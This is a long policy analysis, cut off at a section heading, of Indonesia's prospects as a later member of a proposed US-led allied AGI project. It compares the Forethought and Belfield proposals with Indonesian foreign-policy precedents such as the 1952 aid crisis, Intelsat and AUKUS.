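# Indonesia as a prospective member of an allied AGI coalition

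## What an allied AGI project is and what Indonesia would bring to it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Several companies are trying to build it. Some researchers think governments should take a direct part, and that the United States should build AGI jointly with a small group of allies and open the project to other states afterwards. No such project exists. If one did, Indonesia, the fourth most populous country, would probably have to decide whether to join later on terms others had written, take a limited role, or stay outside.

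Two texts work the idea out in enough detail to test it against a particular country. They are *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very capable AI, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), by Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge. Both are sketches. Forethought's author calls the note's specifics "almost certainly off-base" and does not plan to continue the line of research it came from. In footnotes to the newsletter edition, *An international project to develop AGI*, he adds that he has grown more hesitant about the whole idea, partly because he now thinks ordinary commercial incentives are more likely to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

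Definitions of AGI vary, which matters once a treaty depends on the term. Forethought defines it as a system, or a collection of systems, that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than the relevant humans at any level of expertise. That is a much higher bar than many people have in mind. Since autumn 2026 the US government has called AI in general "Super Intelligence", which is an even looser usage. Under Forethought's draft treaty, an expert committee would decide, if necessary, when AGI had arrived, and the timetable for renegotiating the whole arrangement would start from that date.

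An allied AGI project is a joint programme of the United States and selected partner governments to build AGI. It differs from an inspectorate that sets standards for AI built by others, and from a shared laboratory that works only on safety. It also differs from plans that leave out the United States. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), for instance, proposes that "bridge powers" pool early model training and research and reach the frontier together.

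A state joins the project when it accepts the rules and the burdens that come with them, and hedges when it keeps useful ties with rival powers so as not to depend on either one winning. A government can do both, for example by signing agreements with Washington and Beijing in the same year, but whether it can keep both agreements depends on their terms. Those terms matter for Indonesia, which is already a founding member of the Chinese-led World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) and, by most reports, has not signed the US-led Pax Silica declaration on AI supply chains.

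### Founders, shares and votes in "Intelsat for AGI"

Forethought calls its plan "Intelsat for AGI", after the organisation that built the first global communications satellite network. The plan would begin with advocacy inside the United States, while a few other democracies formed a coalition to bargain together. That coalition would negotiate a deal with Washington, and the resulting group would then invite everyone else to join.

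The project would have nine founders. Five are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence as the Five Eyes. The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which Forethought picks because their role in the supply chain for advanced chips gives them hard power over AI. Taiwan has at least as good a claim on that ground, but Forethought leaves it out of the founding group to make China more likely to join.

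China could join on the same footing as Indonesia. Any government or economic area may become a non-founding member if it buys equity and accepts the rules. Companies may too, though the draft treaty invites only those worth more than $1 trillion. The members could reject an applicant that was willing to pay and comply, but only by the same supermajority they need for their most important decisions.

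Votes are allocated by equity. The United States would hold 52%, and the other eight founders would share 15%. A further 10% would go to all countries "in good standing", half divided equally and half by population. The remaining 23% would be sold in stages to later member countries, companies and individuals, but the companies and individuals could not vote.

With 52% of the votes, the United States wins every ordinary vote alone. Major decisions require two-thirds. The nine founders together hold 67%, a third of a percentage point more than that, so they need no later member's votes when they all agree. If some founders object, the United States needs up to 14.7 percentage points from other members, and a later member can bargain with its votes.

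How much Indonesia could ask for depends on which version of the proposal's voting rule applies. In the summary, a major decision also needs the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine, but the draft treaty in the appendix has no such condition. Under the treaty text, though not under the summary, the United States could outvote all eight of its closest partners with the help of enough latecomers, so a large latecomer would be well worth courting.

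The draft also doesn't say whether non-voting equity counts when calculating the two-thirds majority needed for major decisions. Companies may buy into the 23% but may not vote. If they bought 22 of those 23 points and only voting equity counted, the American 52 would be exactly two-thirds of the remaining 78, and the United States could make major decisions alone. Forethought's summary gives the United States "52% of votes", so this is presumably not the intention, but a government would want the treaty text to settle the point before it paid for a share.

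The major decisions are the only ones over which anyone except the United States has real influence. In the draft treaty they include:

- which AI company gets the development contract, and whether any company gets the intellectual property;
- limits on the "model spec", the document that lays down what the system should value and how it should behave (it should not, for example, be loyal to a single country or person);
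- when to deploy a model, and when to release its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system;
- whether to exclude an applicant, and whether a non-member is in good standing;
- amendments to the treaty and enforcement of the project's agreements.

All other decisions are made by simple majority, which means Washington decides them. Forethought's overview page, *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), describes the core idea as giving other countries influence over a small number of decisions while the United States runs the project from day to day. This is meant to make the plan more politically acceptable in Washington and less likely to be slowed by bureaucracy.

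Founders would also get physical safeguards to stop the United States from seizing the system once AGI exists. Half of the project's computing capacity would be in the United States and half in other founding states. The leaders of every founding state would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If the technique works, each founder would also hold a part of the encrypted weights, and nobody could unlock the whole without two-thirds of the founders. A later member would have none of these safeguards and would have to rely on the founders to restrain one another.

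### What Indonesia would get inside and outside

Forethought does not name Indonesia anywhere in the note. Its place follows from the general clauses, which leave it three possible positions.

| Position | What the state must do | What it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Later member | Contribute money, goods or services; get approval and accept oversight for any training run above 10^27 FLOP; keep the project's other agreements | Everything in the row below, plus profit in proportion to investment, votes, and the right to buy frontier chips |
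| Non-member in good standing | Show verifiably that it has not attempted an unapproved run above 10^27 FLOP; refrain from cyberattacks and other aggression against members | A share of the profits; paid access to selected models; trade in AI products; promises that nobody will use the AI against its sovereignty; a fair share of newly valuable resources |
| Not in good standing | Nothing | No AI-related trade with the project's members |

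The threshold of 10^27 FLOP (arithmetic operations) is about fifty times Belfield's figure for training GPT-4, and no Indonesian developer is known to be close to it. Indonesia would therefore give up almost nothing to receive the benefits of good standing. It would have to promise not to train models above the threshold, which it has no means of doing, and allow someone to check.

Those benefits are real, but Indonesia's share of the equity would be small. If every member of the United Nations were in good standing, the per-country and population formulas would together give Indonesia about 0.2% of the project. The Indonesian government may value the promises about sovereignty more than the dividend, at least if it believes them.

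Full membership would mainly add votes and the right to buy frontier chips. The votes are conditional, because only countries that have contributed more than 1% of the investment sit on the board of governors. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost about $1 trillion by the end of the decade. At that figure, a board seat would cost upwards of $10 billion, or around 0.7% of Indonesia's annual output. It could cost more, because Forethought wants the project to fund runs several times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. The draft treaty lists the right to buy chips only among the benefits to members, so good standing without membership might not be enough for a country that wanted to run advanced AI on its own soil.

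The trade clause is the one most likely to make joining incompatible with hedging. Countries that lose good standing lose all AI-related trade with the project's members, and Forethought mentions China and Russia as possible cases. If China accepts the invitation, or stays below the training threshold, Indonesia could join the project and keep its Chinese partners. If China refuses and trains its own frontier models, which seems much more likely, Indonesia would have to help cut off AI-related trade with it as a condition of membership. Choosing between the project and China would be harder for Indonesia than for the founders, most of which are already American allies.

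### The satellite precedent

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) gives a longer account of the history behind these rules. In August 1962 the US Congress set up COMSAT to build a global satellite system with other nations. COMSAT was a private company, and the President appointed three of its fifteen directors. Two years later the United States, a group of European states, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements that created Intelsat. Members invested capital and paid for what they used. In exchange they got satellite service, a return on their capital and free access to the inventions and technical data.

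Votes depended on expected use, which the negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. The United States was the biggest user and could also count its long domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii and Guam, so it started with 60.1% of the votes. Every founder's share would shrink in proportion as new members joined, but the agreements capped the new members' combined votes at 17% and guaranteed the United States at least 50.5%.

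The United States could not make every decision alone. Fourteen kinds of important decision required the American votes plus another 12.5% of the vote, which meant winning over at least some Europeans. For some of these, including budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if the members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so Europe could delay such a decision but not block it permanently. In practice, the members took most decisions unanimously.

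Indonesia was one of the developing countries that joined after the founders had written these rules. The 17% cap mattered most to these latecomers because they would all have to share it, however many joined. The arrangement was explicitly temporary. Negotiations for a permanent one began in 1969, and the new agreements took effect in February 1973. They capped the American vote at 40%, took management of the system away from COMSAT by 1979 and added an assembly in which each country had one vote. Forethought also copies the idea of starting with a temporary agreement. Its treaty would give way to a permanent settlement no later than five years after AGI or in 2045, whichever came first.

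### A partnership on the model of a fighter jet

Belfield's proposal offers fewer formal rights. His paper describes four institutions that could grow out of one another, the last of which is a "US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership" that would carry out the largest training runs. The allies he has in mind are liberal democracies with close ties to the United States: the United Kingdom and other European partners, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia. The leading Western chip and AI companies would also take part.

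Others have called such a project a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory. Belfield thinks the comparison is misleading, because CERN's work has little military use and rivals can safely share it. He prefers a comparison with the F-35 fighter programme. The United States leads that programme, one main contractor builds the aircraft, and partner states fall into three tiers based on how much they pay. Their payments also determine how much technology they receive and how early they get the planes.

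The first of his three arguments against a purely American project is its cost. He expected the cost of a frontier training run to rise from tens of millions of dollars in 2024 to tens of billions within a decade, and the computing cluster to cost roughly ten times as much as the run. Allies could take on some of the debt.

The second part is resources. The United States designs the chips, but the machines and factories that make them are largely Dutch, Taiwanese, South Korean and Japanese. Britain and Canada have researchers, and Canada, France and Scandinavia have cheap power. These resources also give the allies some leverage, since they could in principle withhold them and start their own project. Belfield gives this threat little weight, because the East Asian allies depend on the United States for their defence and all of the allies would rather join an American project than compete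 with one.

Third, an allied project would have to share information among its member governments, and a reckless decision is harder to take when other governments have to hear about it first. Rivals would also have less reason to fear a surprise attack, because an American president would find it hard to prepare one secretly with half a dozen allies involved in the project. And since the coalition would control most of the chip supply, it could slow down and test its systems properly.

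Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven criteria. The allied project comes first on five (legitimacy, safety, avoiding races, keeping the peace and resistance to misuse), second on security, and last on feasibility. These rankings are one author's judgements and are not based on measurements. Ranking the allied project last on feasibility is a serious concession, because its other advantages depend on it happening.

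Belfield considers three ways to make decisions: consensus, one vote per state, and votes weighted by contribution. He expects the US government to reject all three for fear of gridlock or being outvoted. He thinks it would more likely make the decisions itself, with the other members informed and able to give their views. Their protection would be whatever terms they had negotiated before joining, and the threat to leave. Under Forethought's proposal, by contrast, a founding member could block a major decision if enough other members agreed.

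Indonesia does not appear in the body of this paper either, and it would find Belfield's membership test harder to pass than Forethought's. Forethought's later members need money and a willingness to follow rules, whereas Belfield's partners need to be American allies. Indonesia is a democracy but has no defence treaty with the United States. Its nearest way in would be the Secure Chips Agreement, another of Belfield's four institutions, which he suggests might be a condition of entry. Members of that agreement would track their most advanced chips and follow the safeguards of an international AI agency, and non-members could not import such chips in large quantities. Belfield expects big importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to resent this, and Indonesia would have the same complaint if it were building large data centres.

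Participating states would get access to the finished model, either over the internet from a central provider or through a licensed domestic body that held a copy. Belfield discusses other countries only in a footnote. He sets out the moral case for sharing benefits with the Global South, then notes that many international agreements look more like deals, as when poorer countries grant access to genetic resources in exchange for a share of the proceeds. He leaves to further research what such countries could offer an AI project, which is the main question for Indonesia.

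He rules out Chinese participation altogether because of espionage. Joining his partnership would therefore require Indonesia to take sides between its members and China from the first day, whereas under Forethought's plan, whether Indonesia had to take sides would depend on what Beijing did.

### The objection to a small founding group

Nine founders, or a dozen allies, would write rules for a technology that affects everybody. Forethought itself raises the objection that the founding group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population". *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) describes a "glaring absence" of leadership by African, Asian and Latin American countries in AI governance generally, even as international agreements have multiplied. Indonesia is an obvious example of this absence, since it has more people than any proposed founder except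 the United States.

The objection also has a strategic version. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) contrasts clubs, which accept a smaller membership in order to stay cohesive, with bodies open to every state, whose founding language stresses equality, sovereignty and development. China has sponsored bodies of the open kind. A country left out of the American club can join one of these instead, and will have been a member for some time before its American invitation arrives.

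Forethought replies that small groups agree faster, and cites Intelsat as evidence. According to its history, within a month of the 1962 Act the US government had decided to keep the United Nations and the developing countries out of the talks. The US feared that the Soviet Union would use the United Nations to cause delay. It also wanted weighted votes, and expected poorer states to insist on one vote each. It did take seriously the resistance from European governments, which had colonial cable and radio networks to protect, so it approached them directly. It assumed the developing countries would be easy to persuade afterwards. The talks took two years, and the satellites covered the globe five years after that.

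This is only one case, and the size of the group was only one of the causes. Forethought lists two others: the United States was in a hurry, and the signatories could put off their hardest disagreements because the agreements were interim. The Europeans also had no serious alternative, since they could not build a rival system. The United States needs its allies more for AGI than it did then, and Forethought accepts that this could slow the bargaining. Still, adding dozens of governments seems unlikely to speed it up, and legal limits on sharing military technology would be a greater obstacle in a larger group.

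Latecomers to an AGI project, such as Indonesia, may not be able to count on the terms improving as Intelsat's did. In 1964 everyone assumed that American dominance in satellites would fade, so a promise to renegotiate was valuable. American dominance in AGI might grow instead, and Forethought notes that Washington would then be less willing to make such a deal. The early decisions may also be harder to undo. By the time members discussed a permanent treaty, the founders could have had AGI for up to five years and already settled what the system values and who controls it.

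### Indonesia's profile, and the evidence on how it would choose

Indonesia is an archipelago of about 285 million people, more than half of whom live on Java. Its economy is the largest in Southeast Asia, producing roughly $1.4 trillion a year at market exchange rates, but that is only about $5,000 per person. It is a presidential republic in which voters directly elect the president, who can serve at most two five-year terms. Prabowo Subianto has held the office since October 2024. The constitution requires parliament to approve treaties that have broad consequences for people's lives or burden the state's finances, and an agreement to buy into an AGI project would surely count.

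Indonesia was one of the five countries that founded the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) in 1967. ASEAN now has eleven members, and its secretariat is in Jakarta. Indonesia has around two-fifths of ASEAN's population and a third of its economic output, and is its only member in the G20 group of large economies. ASEAN works by consensus and has no common foreign policy, so Indonesia could not commit its neighbours to an AGI project or count on them to follow, though its example would influence them.

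Indonesia is a poor match for the founding members that the two proposals describe. It is outside the Five Eyes, makes none of the machines or chips that AI developers cannot do without, and could afford a modest stake at most. But its size offers a large market and a partial answer to the charge that the project is unrepresentative. Indonesia also has minerals that electronics and battery makers want, and land and power for data centres near Singapore. These are reasons to invite it after the founders, though how strong they are depends on details of supply and law that neither Forethought nor Belfield discusses.

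No allied AGI project exists, so no government has invited Indonesia to join one, and Indonesia has not officially refused. We would learn little from a minister's answer to a hypothetical question, because it would not commit the government to anything.

Indonesia's choices in similar situations, when it had something to lose, are evidence of how it might respond to an invitation. It has entered US-led programmes whose rules others wrote. It joined BRICS, the grouping named after Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, and signed a trade agreement with the United States a year later. It has dealt with both the United States and China over AI organisations, minerals, data centres and chips. Each case shares some feature with the hypothetical invitation: late entry, a demand to limit dealings with China, or a benefit reserved for members. None shares all three, so a pattern across several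 cases should count for more than any single case.

The main reason to distrust this method comes from Forethought. If governments believed that AGI was close, and that whoever lacked it risked losing all power over their own affairs, their situation would be so different from today's that past conduct would be a poor guide. This objection is fair for the final months before AGI. But an invitation might well come earlier, while officials in Jakarta still thought of AI as an important industry, and they would then probably handle it much as they have handled other important industries.

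## The free-and-active doctrine and past US-led programmes

Indonesian governments have explained their foreign policy by the doctrine of *bebas-aktif* (free and active) since before the country was fully independent. Under this doctrine, Indonesia judges each issue for itself without joining a bloc, and takes an active part in international affairs. A president who wanted to join an allied AGI project would have to show that membership was compatible with it. The doctrine is loose enough that he could probably find an argument, but his opponents could cite some well-known precedents against him.

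### The doctrine from 1948 to the 1999 law

Mohammad Hatta, then both vice-president and prime minister, set out the free-and-active doctrine on 2 September 1948 in a speech to the working committee of the provisional parliament. Indonesians still know the speech as "rowing between two reefs". At the time, Indonesia was fighting the Netherlands for independence, and the left-wing opposition, led by the Communists, wanted it to side with the Soviet Union. Hatta asked whether Indonesians had to choose between Russia and America. In the translation in *Indonesia's Foreign Policy/The Principles of the Foreign Policy* (2016), he said Indonesia must not become "the object of an international conflict" but must remain "the subject", with the right to decide its own destiny.

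Hatta gave his fullest explanation five years later in an American journal article, *Indonesia's Foreign Policy* (Hatta, 1953). He denied that the policy was neutrality, because a member of the United Nations cannot be impartial once the Security Council has ruled that a state has acted unlawfully. Indonesia would stay out of both blocs and any third bloc meant to balance them. It would accept help from any country as long as this did not reduce its independence.

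Hatta's reasons were mostly practical. The government had recently put down several armed revolts and was still fighting another, and siding with either great power would have made it much harder to hold the country together. Indonesia lived by exporting raw materials, so it needed to avoid tying itself to a few foreign economies. Neither the Soviet Union nor China shared a border with Indonesia or could threaten it directly. This last reason is weaker now, because China claims waters near the Natuna islands where Indonesia has exclusive economic rights.

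Hatta also quotes a more exact definition, which Prime Minister Wilopo gave after taking office in April 1952. Indonesia would not permanently side with either bloc, but it did not promise to stay out of every dispute between them. When it took a position, it would do so in keeping with the "conditions or pledges which it may have to accept". So even the early doctrine allowed for conditional agreements.

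The Bandung conference of 29 Asian and African governments, which Indonesia hosted in April 1955, also left room for defence pacts. Pakistan, Turkey, Thailand and the Philippines attended although they belonged to US-backed pacts, and China attended too. The ten principles in the final communiqué therefore recognise each country's right to collective self-defence, but ask countries not to use collective defence arrangements to serve the particular interests of a great power.

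Under Law 37 of 1999 on foreign relations, Indonesia's foreign policy follows the free-and-active principle in the service of the national interest. The law's official explanation adds that this is not a policy of neutrality, and that Indonesia does not bind itself *a priori* to one world power. The law does not list forbidden agreements. *Recalibrating Indonesia's Foreign Policy* (Alexandra, Mantong et al., 2025), a monograph from the Jakarta think tank CSIS, points out that the law gives limited guidance on how to set priorities or coordinate policy.

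In practice, Indonesian governments have treated the doctrine as a firm ban on joining military alliances and hosting foreign bases. The ban on bases also covers some temporary access. In 2020, according to Indonesian officials, Jakarta turned down an American request to let maritime patrol aircraft land and refuel. Nearly all military cooperation short of that is allowed. Indonesia buys weapons from several suppliers and holds exercises with American and Chinese forces, often, as Alexandra and colleagues note, in close succession.

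An AGI project would not obviously fall under either prohibition. It might put a data centre in Indonesia, which critics could liken to a base if foreign personnel ran its security. The *a priori* test is probably harder to pass. A treaty that listed specific duties could pass it, but on a natural reading, one that obliged members to follow whatever the United States later decided about AI could not.

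### How a treaty is approved

The constitution gives parliament a say over agreements with broad consequences, and Law 24 of 2000 on international agreements sets out the procedure. A ministry that wants an agreement first consults the foreign minister, who approves the delegation's negotiating guidelines. After signature, the government can ratify a routine agreement by presidential regulation, and parliament receives a copy. Ratification requires an act of parliament if the agreement concerns defence and security, sovereignty, new legal norms, foreign loans or a few other listed subjects. In 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled that the list is not exhaustive, so agreements on other subjects also go to parliament if their consequences are serious enough.

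A full AGI treaty would involve several of the listed subjects, but a non-binding declaration would involve none, and ministers could sign it on their own authority. Even without the free-and-active doctrine, an Indonesian government would therefore have a reason to prefer the loosest form of participation on offer.

Parliament has used this power. In 2007 Indonesia and Singapore signed a defence cooperation agreement that would have let Singapore's forces train in Indonesian territory. It was packaged with an extradition treaty that Jakarta badly wanted, but members of parliament objected to the training provisions and the agreement never took effect. The two governments signed a new version in 2022, and it took effect in 2024. A treaty signed by the president could therefore wait years to take effect. Today's parliament is friendlier than most, however, because nearly all its parties support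 Prabowo.

### The 1952 aid agreement

Indonesia's first serious argument over the terms of a US-led programme concerned $8 million in aid. The United States had been giving Indonesia economic and technical aid since 1950 and had begun equipping its police. In October 1951 the US Congress replaced the old aid legislation with the Mutual Security Act, which attached political conditions to aid.

The dispute was about the difference between the two parts of Section 511 of the Act. Section 511(b) required a country that received only economic or technical aid to promise to help promote international goodwill, maintain world peace and remove causes of tension. Section 511(a) required much more of a country that also received military aid, including a full contribution to "the defensive strength of the free world", with "free world" being Washington's name for its own side.

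On 5 January 1952 Foreign Minister Ahmad Subardjo accepted the 511(a) terms in an exchange of notes with the American ambassador, Merle Cochran, without taking the agreement to the full cabinet or to parliament. When it became public, members of parliament protested that the government had secretly given up the independent policy. TIME's *Indonesia Born Yesterday* reported that the uproar might bring the government down. Subardjo resigned, and by the end of February so had Prime Minister Sukiman's whole cabinet, because, as TIME put it, accepting the money had meant a formal declaration for the West.

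Hatta may not have objected. *The Ambassador in Indonesia (Cochran) to the Department of State* reports that the head of President Sukarno's civil staff visited Cochran at home in April and said that both Sukarno and Hatta would want the new government to honour the assurances. This is second-hand, and Cochran had a strong reason to report good news about an agreement he had negotiated. But if it is right, Hatta, who wrote the doctrine, could accept a text that parliament thought violated it, and the politics of the moment decided the question rather than the doctrine's wording.

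According to a State Department telegram of May 1952, Wilopo's new cabinet accepted that the agreement was binding but would not support it. American officials were divided. One in Washington thought that Cochran was mistaking his own quarrels with Indonesian politicians for hostility to aid in general, and was in effect steering the programme towards a "natural death".

The State Department's *The Acting Secretary of State to the Embassy in Indonesia* recorded that by June the Indonesian ambassador in Washington had raised the possibility of the eventual solution, a "Burma formula" under which Indonesia would give only the 511(b) assurances. These would qualify it for economic and technical aid, but not for grants of military equipment. In July US officials explained that a civilian agency, the Technical Cooperation Administration, would now run the programme. According to the State Department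 record, Foreign Minister Mukarto replied that hostility to anything connected with the Mutual Security Act was still an obstacle.

In September Jakarta formally asked to replace the agreement. Washington preferred to keep it, but by October the State Department worried that delaying a reply would look like holding Indonesia to its January promises. Cochran reported the settlement to Washington by telegram on 12 January 1953. A new agreement covered economic and technical cooperation, and Indonesia, which had been getting police equipment free, would pay for the rest of it. Mukarto told Cochran that he had cleared the texts with the cabinet and his own party's leaders, and would submit them to parliament's foreign affairs committee. He expected little opposition.

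The settlement is better evidence than the crisis because Indonesia rejected one version of the programme and accepted another within a year, under the same constitution and with the same donor. Most of the aid was the same, but the government avoided the military assurances by paying for the part that required them, and it consulted the people Subardjo had ignored. Since the terms and the procedure changed together, we can't tell which mattered more.

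### Intelsat, Indosat and Palapa

Indonesia's participation in Intelsat, the American-led satellite network, went far more smoothly, though the terms were in some ways worse. General Suharto had taken over from Sukarno by then and wanted American capital. In 1967 he approved an investment by the American firm International Telephone and Telegraph (ITT), which VOI's *President Soeharto's Indosat Building Inaugurated In History Today, April 3, 1989* describes as the second of his rule, after the mining company Freeport's.

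ITT founded a subsidiary, Indosat, in November of that year to build and run the ground station that would connect Indonesia to the network. The station opened at Jatiluhur in West Java in 1969. Djiwatampu recalls in *Role of Satellites in Indonesian National Development* that international calls had until then gone by unreliable high-frequency radio. Average income was less than $100 a year, and the government could not have paid for a station itself.

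In return, ITT received all rights to Indonesia's international communications for 20 years, until 1989. Indonesia got half of Indosat's profit whenever the return on investment exceeded 8% a year. Djiwatampu concedes that the government "had little choice", but calls the deal a win-win. He writes as an Indonesian telecommunications official who took part in much of what he describes, and his account may make events seem tidier than they were.

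The exclusive rights became a problem when undersea cables improved. Indonesia and Singapore were planning a cable as part of a regional network, and the agreement with ITT was an obstacle. The government negotiated an early end to the agreement and bought all of Indosat's shares in December 1980. Djiwatampu puts the price at about $70 million, ten times ITT's original investment, because ITT wanted compensation for nine years of lost profit. Five years later Indosat's turnover was half a billion dollars. The company now sells AI computing.

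Meanwhile Indonesia had set up its own satellite system to link its islands, becoming the first developing country to have a domestic one. According to Parapak, in *Indonesia*, only three countries had done so earlier. An American company made the first two Palapa satellites, and NASA launched them in 1976 and 1977. Indonesia later leased capacity to its ASEAN neighbours. Intelsat did not forbid any of this, though members had to coordinate their systems with it. Djiwatampu remembers that coordinating Palapa with both Intelsat and the Russian system was very difficult.

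Owning satellites also changed what Indonesia wanted from international rules. At a 1985 conference on satellite orbits, many developing countries feared that rich countries would fill the available positions, and proposed reserving most of them in equal shares. Indonesia was doing well under "first come, first served". It apologised to the other developing countries and proposed keeping the reserved portion small, as Canada had also proposed on behalf of the industrialised countries. If Indonesia had a valuable stake in an AGI project, it might likewise defend rules that favour existing participants.

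| | Mutual Security aid, 1952 | Intelsat, from the late 1960s |
|---|---|---|
| What Indonesia received | $8 million of economic and technical aid, and police equipment | International telephone links, and a share of Indosat's profit |
| What it promised | To contribute to the defence of the "free world" | To give ITT exclusive rights for 20 years |
| Reaction at home | Outcry in parliament | No comparable crisis |
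| Outcome | The cabinet fell; Indonesia got new terms within a year | Indonesia bought out ITT nine years early |

The quiet over Indosat may not show that Indonesians accept foreign ownership more readily than a pledge of alignment, because critics may have been unable to speak safely. In 1952 a hostile parliament could bring a cabinet down. By 1967 the army had destroyed the Communist Party, which would have objected most strongly to ITT, and parliament did not defy Suharto. The 1953 settlement is better evidence of what Indonesians would accept, because critics were free to object to its revised terms and let it through.

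Indonesia today is somewhere between the two. Critics can object and the press reports their objections, but the president serves a fixed term and parliament cannot remove him just because it dislikes an agreement. An unpopular AGI treaty would more likely stall than bring down a government.

### AUKUS and the treaties with Australia

Indonesia has also had to respond to an allied technology programme that it was not part of. In September 2021 Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States announced AUKUS, which they had negotiated in secret. Its main purpose is to give Australia nuclear-powered submarines, and a second part covers advanced technologies, including AI. All three countries would be founders in Forethought's proposal.

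The foreign ministry responded within two days. It took note of the submarine decision "cautiously", said it was deeply concerned about a continuing arms race and the projection of power in the region, and reminded Australia of its nuclear non-proliferation duties. Indonesia then argued for closer international oversight of the nuclear material in naval reactors at the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, where it had a vote. Prabowo, then defence minister, was milder than the diplomats. He repeated the official worry about an arms race, but said he understood and respected countries that acted to protect themselves.

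None of this stopped Indonesia from making security agreements with Australia. In August 2024 the two countries signed a defence cooperation agreement that makes it easier for their forces to train and operate together. In February 2026 Prabowo and the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, signed a treaty under which their governments consult regularly on security and, if either faces a threat, consider what to do separately or together. The treaty does not oblige either country to defend the other, so Indonesia can say it is not an alliance.

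The new treaty closely follows one that Suharto signed in 1995, which his government also negotiated in secret. Indonesia cancelled that treaty in 1999, when Australia led the international force in East Timor. So secret negotiation does not always cause an immediate crisis, but it can leave an agreement with few defenders when relations worsen.

Indonesia's response to AUKUS is probably the best guide to how it would react if allies launched an AGI project without it. On that precedent, Jakarta would express concern and press for international inspection while continuing to work with the members on other things. That would leave it free to join later.

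### Does Prabowo still follow the doctrine?

Prabowo, who now applies the doctrine, runs foreign policy more personally than his predecessor, Joko Widodo, did. He travels constantly and appointed a loyalist, Sugiono, as foreign minister instead of the usual career diplomat. Analysts disagree about whether he is carrying out the doctrine in his own way or only citing it.

Sebastian and Nurshadrina (2025) defend Prabowo in *Unpacking Self-Sufficiency in Prabowo's Free and Active Foreign Policy*. They think he wants Indonesia to work with every country without depending on any, which they regard as the free-and-active doctrine in different words. He pursues deals with whoever can help him meet domestic goals such as free school meals and energy self-sufficiency. A Chinese partner may replace ExxonMobil, which withdrew from the Natuna gas field, while for nuclear power he has turned to American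 technology. They see even joining BRICS as a pragmatic economic decision.

Critics say that Indonesia's agreements may each be defensible, but together they leave the country less able to refuse Beijing and more exposed to punishment from Washington. Deng and Arifianto (2025), in *An Analysis of Indonesia's Foreign Policy under Prabowo*, argue that Prabowo's pursuit of growth comes at the expense of hedging. In June 2025 he missed the G7 summit in Canada and went to an economic forum in St Petersburg, where the Indonesian and Russian sovereign wealth funds announced a joint investment platform. China dominates Indonesia's nickel processing so thoroughly that other investors have left.

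Both pairs of authors work at the same institute in Singapore and largely agree on the facts. They disagree about whether the doctrine concerns how Indonesia chooses or the position it ends up in. Prabowo easily meets the doctrine if "free" means that nobody dictates the choice, but he doesn't, or at least not clearly, if it means avoiding dependence. Hatta held both views. He rejected permanent pledges and also said that Indonesia could not reconcile itself to being tied to the economies of a few nations.

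Alexandra and colleagues think the old vocabulary of neutrality and traditional non-alignment is part of the problem. They argue that countries now align issue by issue, so Indonesia must move towards what they call strategic flexibility. That would make a limited role in a US-led AI project easier to justify. But they do not suggest that Indonesia give up its autonomy, and it would find it hard to stay flexible under a treaty that determines whom members may trade with.

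Prabowo's way of making decisions may affect Indonesia's response to an AGI coalition invitation as much as his view of the doctrine does. In November 2024 he signed a joint statement in Beijing that referred to "overlapping claims" in the South China Sea. Indonesia had always denied that any overlap existed, because it rejects the legal basis of China's claim. Two days later his foreign minister insisted that the statement did not recognise China's position. Deng and Arifianto mention the suggestion that signing it was simply a mistake. A president who decides personally and quickly could accept an invitation that the foreign ministry would have studied for a year. If he did, the other members could not be sure from his signature alone what Indonesia thought it had agreed to.

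### Which precedent an AGI project would resemble

The two older cases suggest what to look for in an invitation.

| Feature | Closer to the 1952 agreement | Closer to Intelsat |
|---|---|---|
| Military use | Members support a common defence effort | Members buy a civilian service |
| Secrecy | Ministers accept terms that parliament has not seen | Parliament sees the whole treaty; only the technology is secret |
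| China | Members must limit their dealings with China | China may join, or members may deal with it freely |

Belfield's partnership would resemble the 1952 agreement on at least two of the three points, because he models it on a fighter aircraft programme and excludes China from the start. It would probably also have classified annexes, and an Indonesian government that accepted them without showing them to parliament would repeat Subardjo's mistake.

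Forethought's plan looks more like Intelsat, by design, but it is stricter in one respect. Intelsat let Indonesia build its own Palapa satellites, whereas the AGI project would forbid members to train large models without approval. Indonesia might cite Palapa as a precedent and ask for the right to build its own AI systems later, when it could afford them.

The China clause seems the most serious of the three features. Jakarta has tolerated other countries' military programmes, as it did with AUKUS, and its ministers can remedy a treaty's secrecy by taking it to parliament. A duty to limit dealings with China would bind Indonesia itself, and would be the kind of standing commitment to one side that Wilopo ruled out. It would also cost Indonesia much more than in 1952, because China is now its largest trading partner. Suharto didn't face this problem with Intelsat, because he had already frozen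 relations with Beijing for his own reasons, and China joined the network in 1977 anyway.

The 1953 settlement suggests an offer that Indonesia would find easier to accept. The founders could put civilian access in one agreement and military cooperation in another, and let Indonesia sign only the first. Separating the two would be harder than it was with police equipment, since the same AI model can plan a vaccination campaign or a cyberattack. Indonesia would have to rely on written limits on how members used the models, and as a late member it would have little power to enforce them.

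## Joining BRICS in 2025 while applying to the OECD

President Joko Widodo attended the August 2023 BRICS summit in Johannesburg, where the members were about to expand the group, but left without applying to join. By January 2025 Indonesia was a full member and also a candidate for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly rich democracies that includes the United States. Other countries had written the rules of both groups, as the founders of an allied AGI project would write its rules, but the OECD requires far more of new members than BRICS, which requires almost nothing.

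### Widodo waits, Prabowo applies

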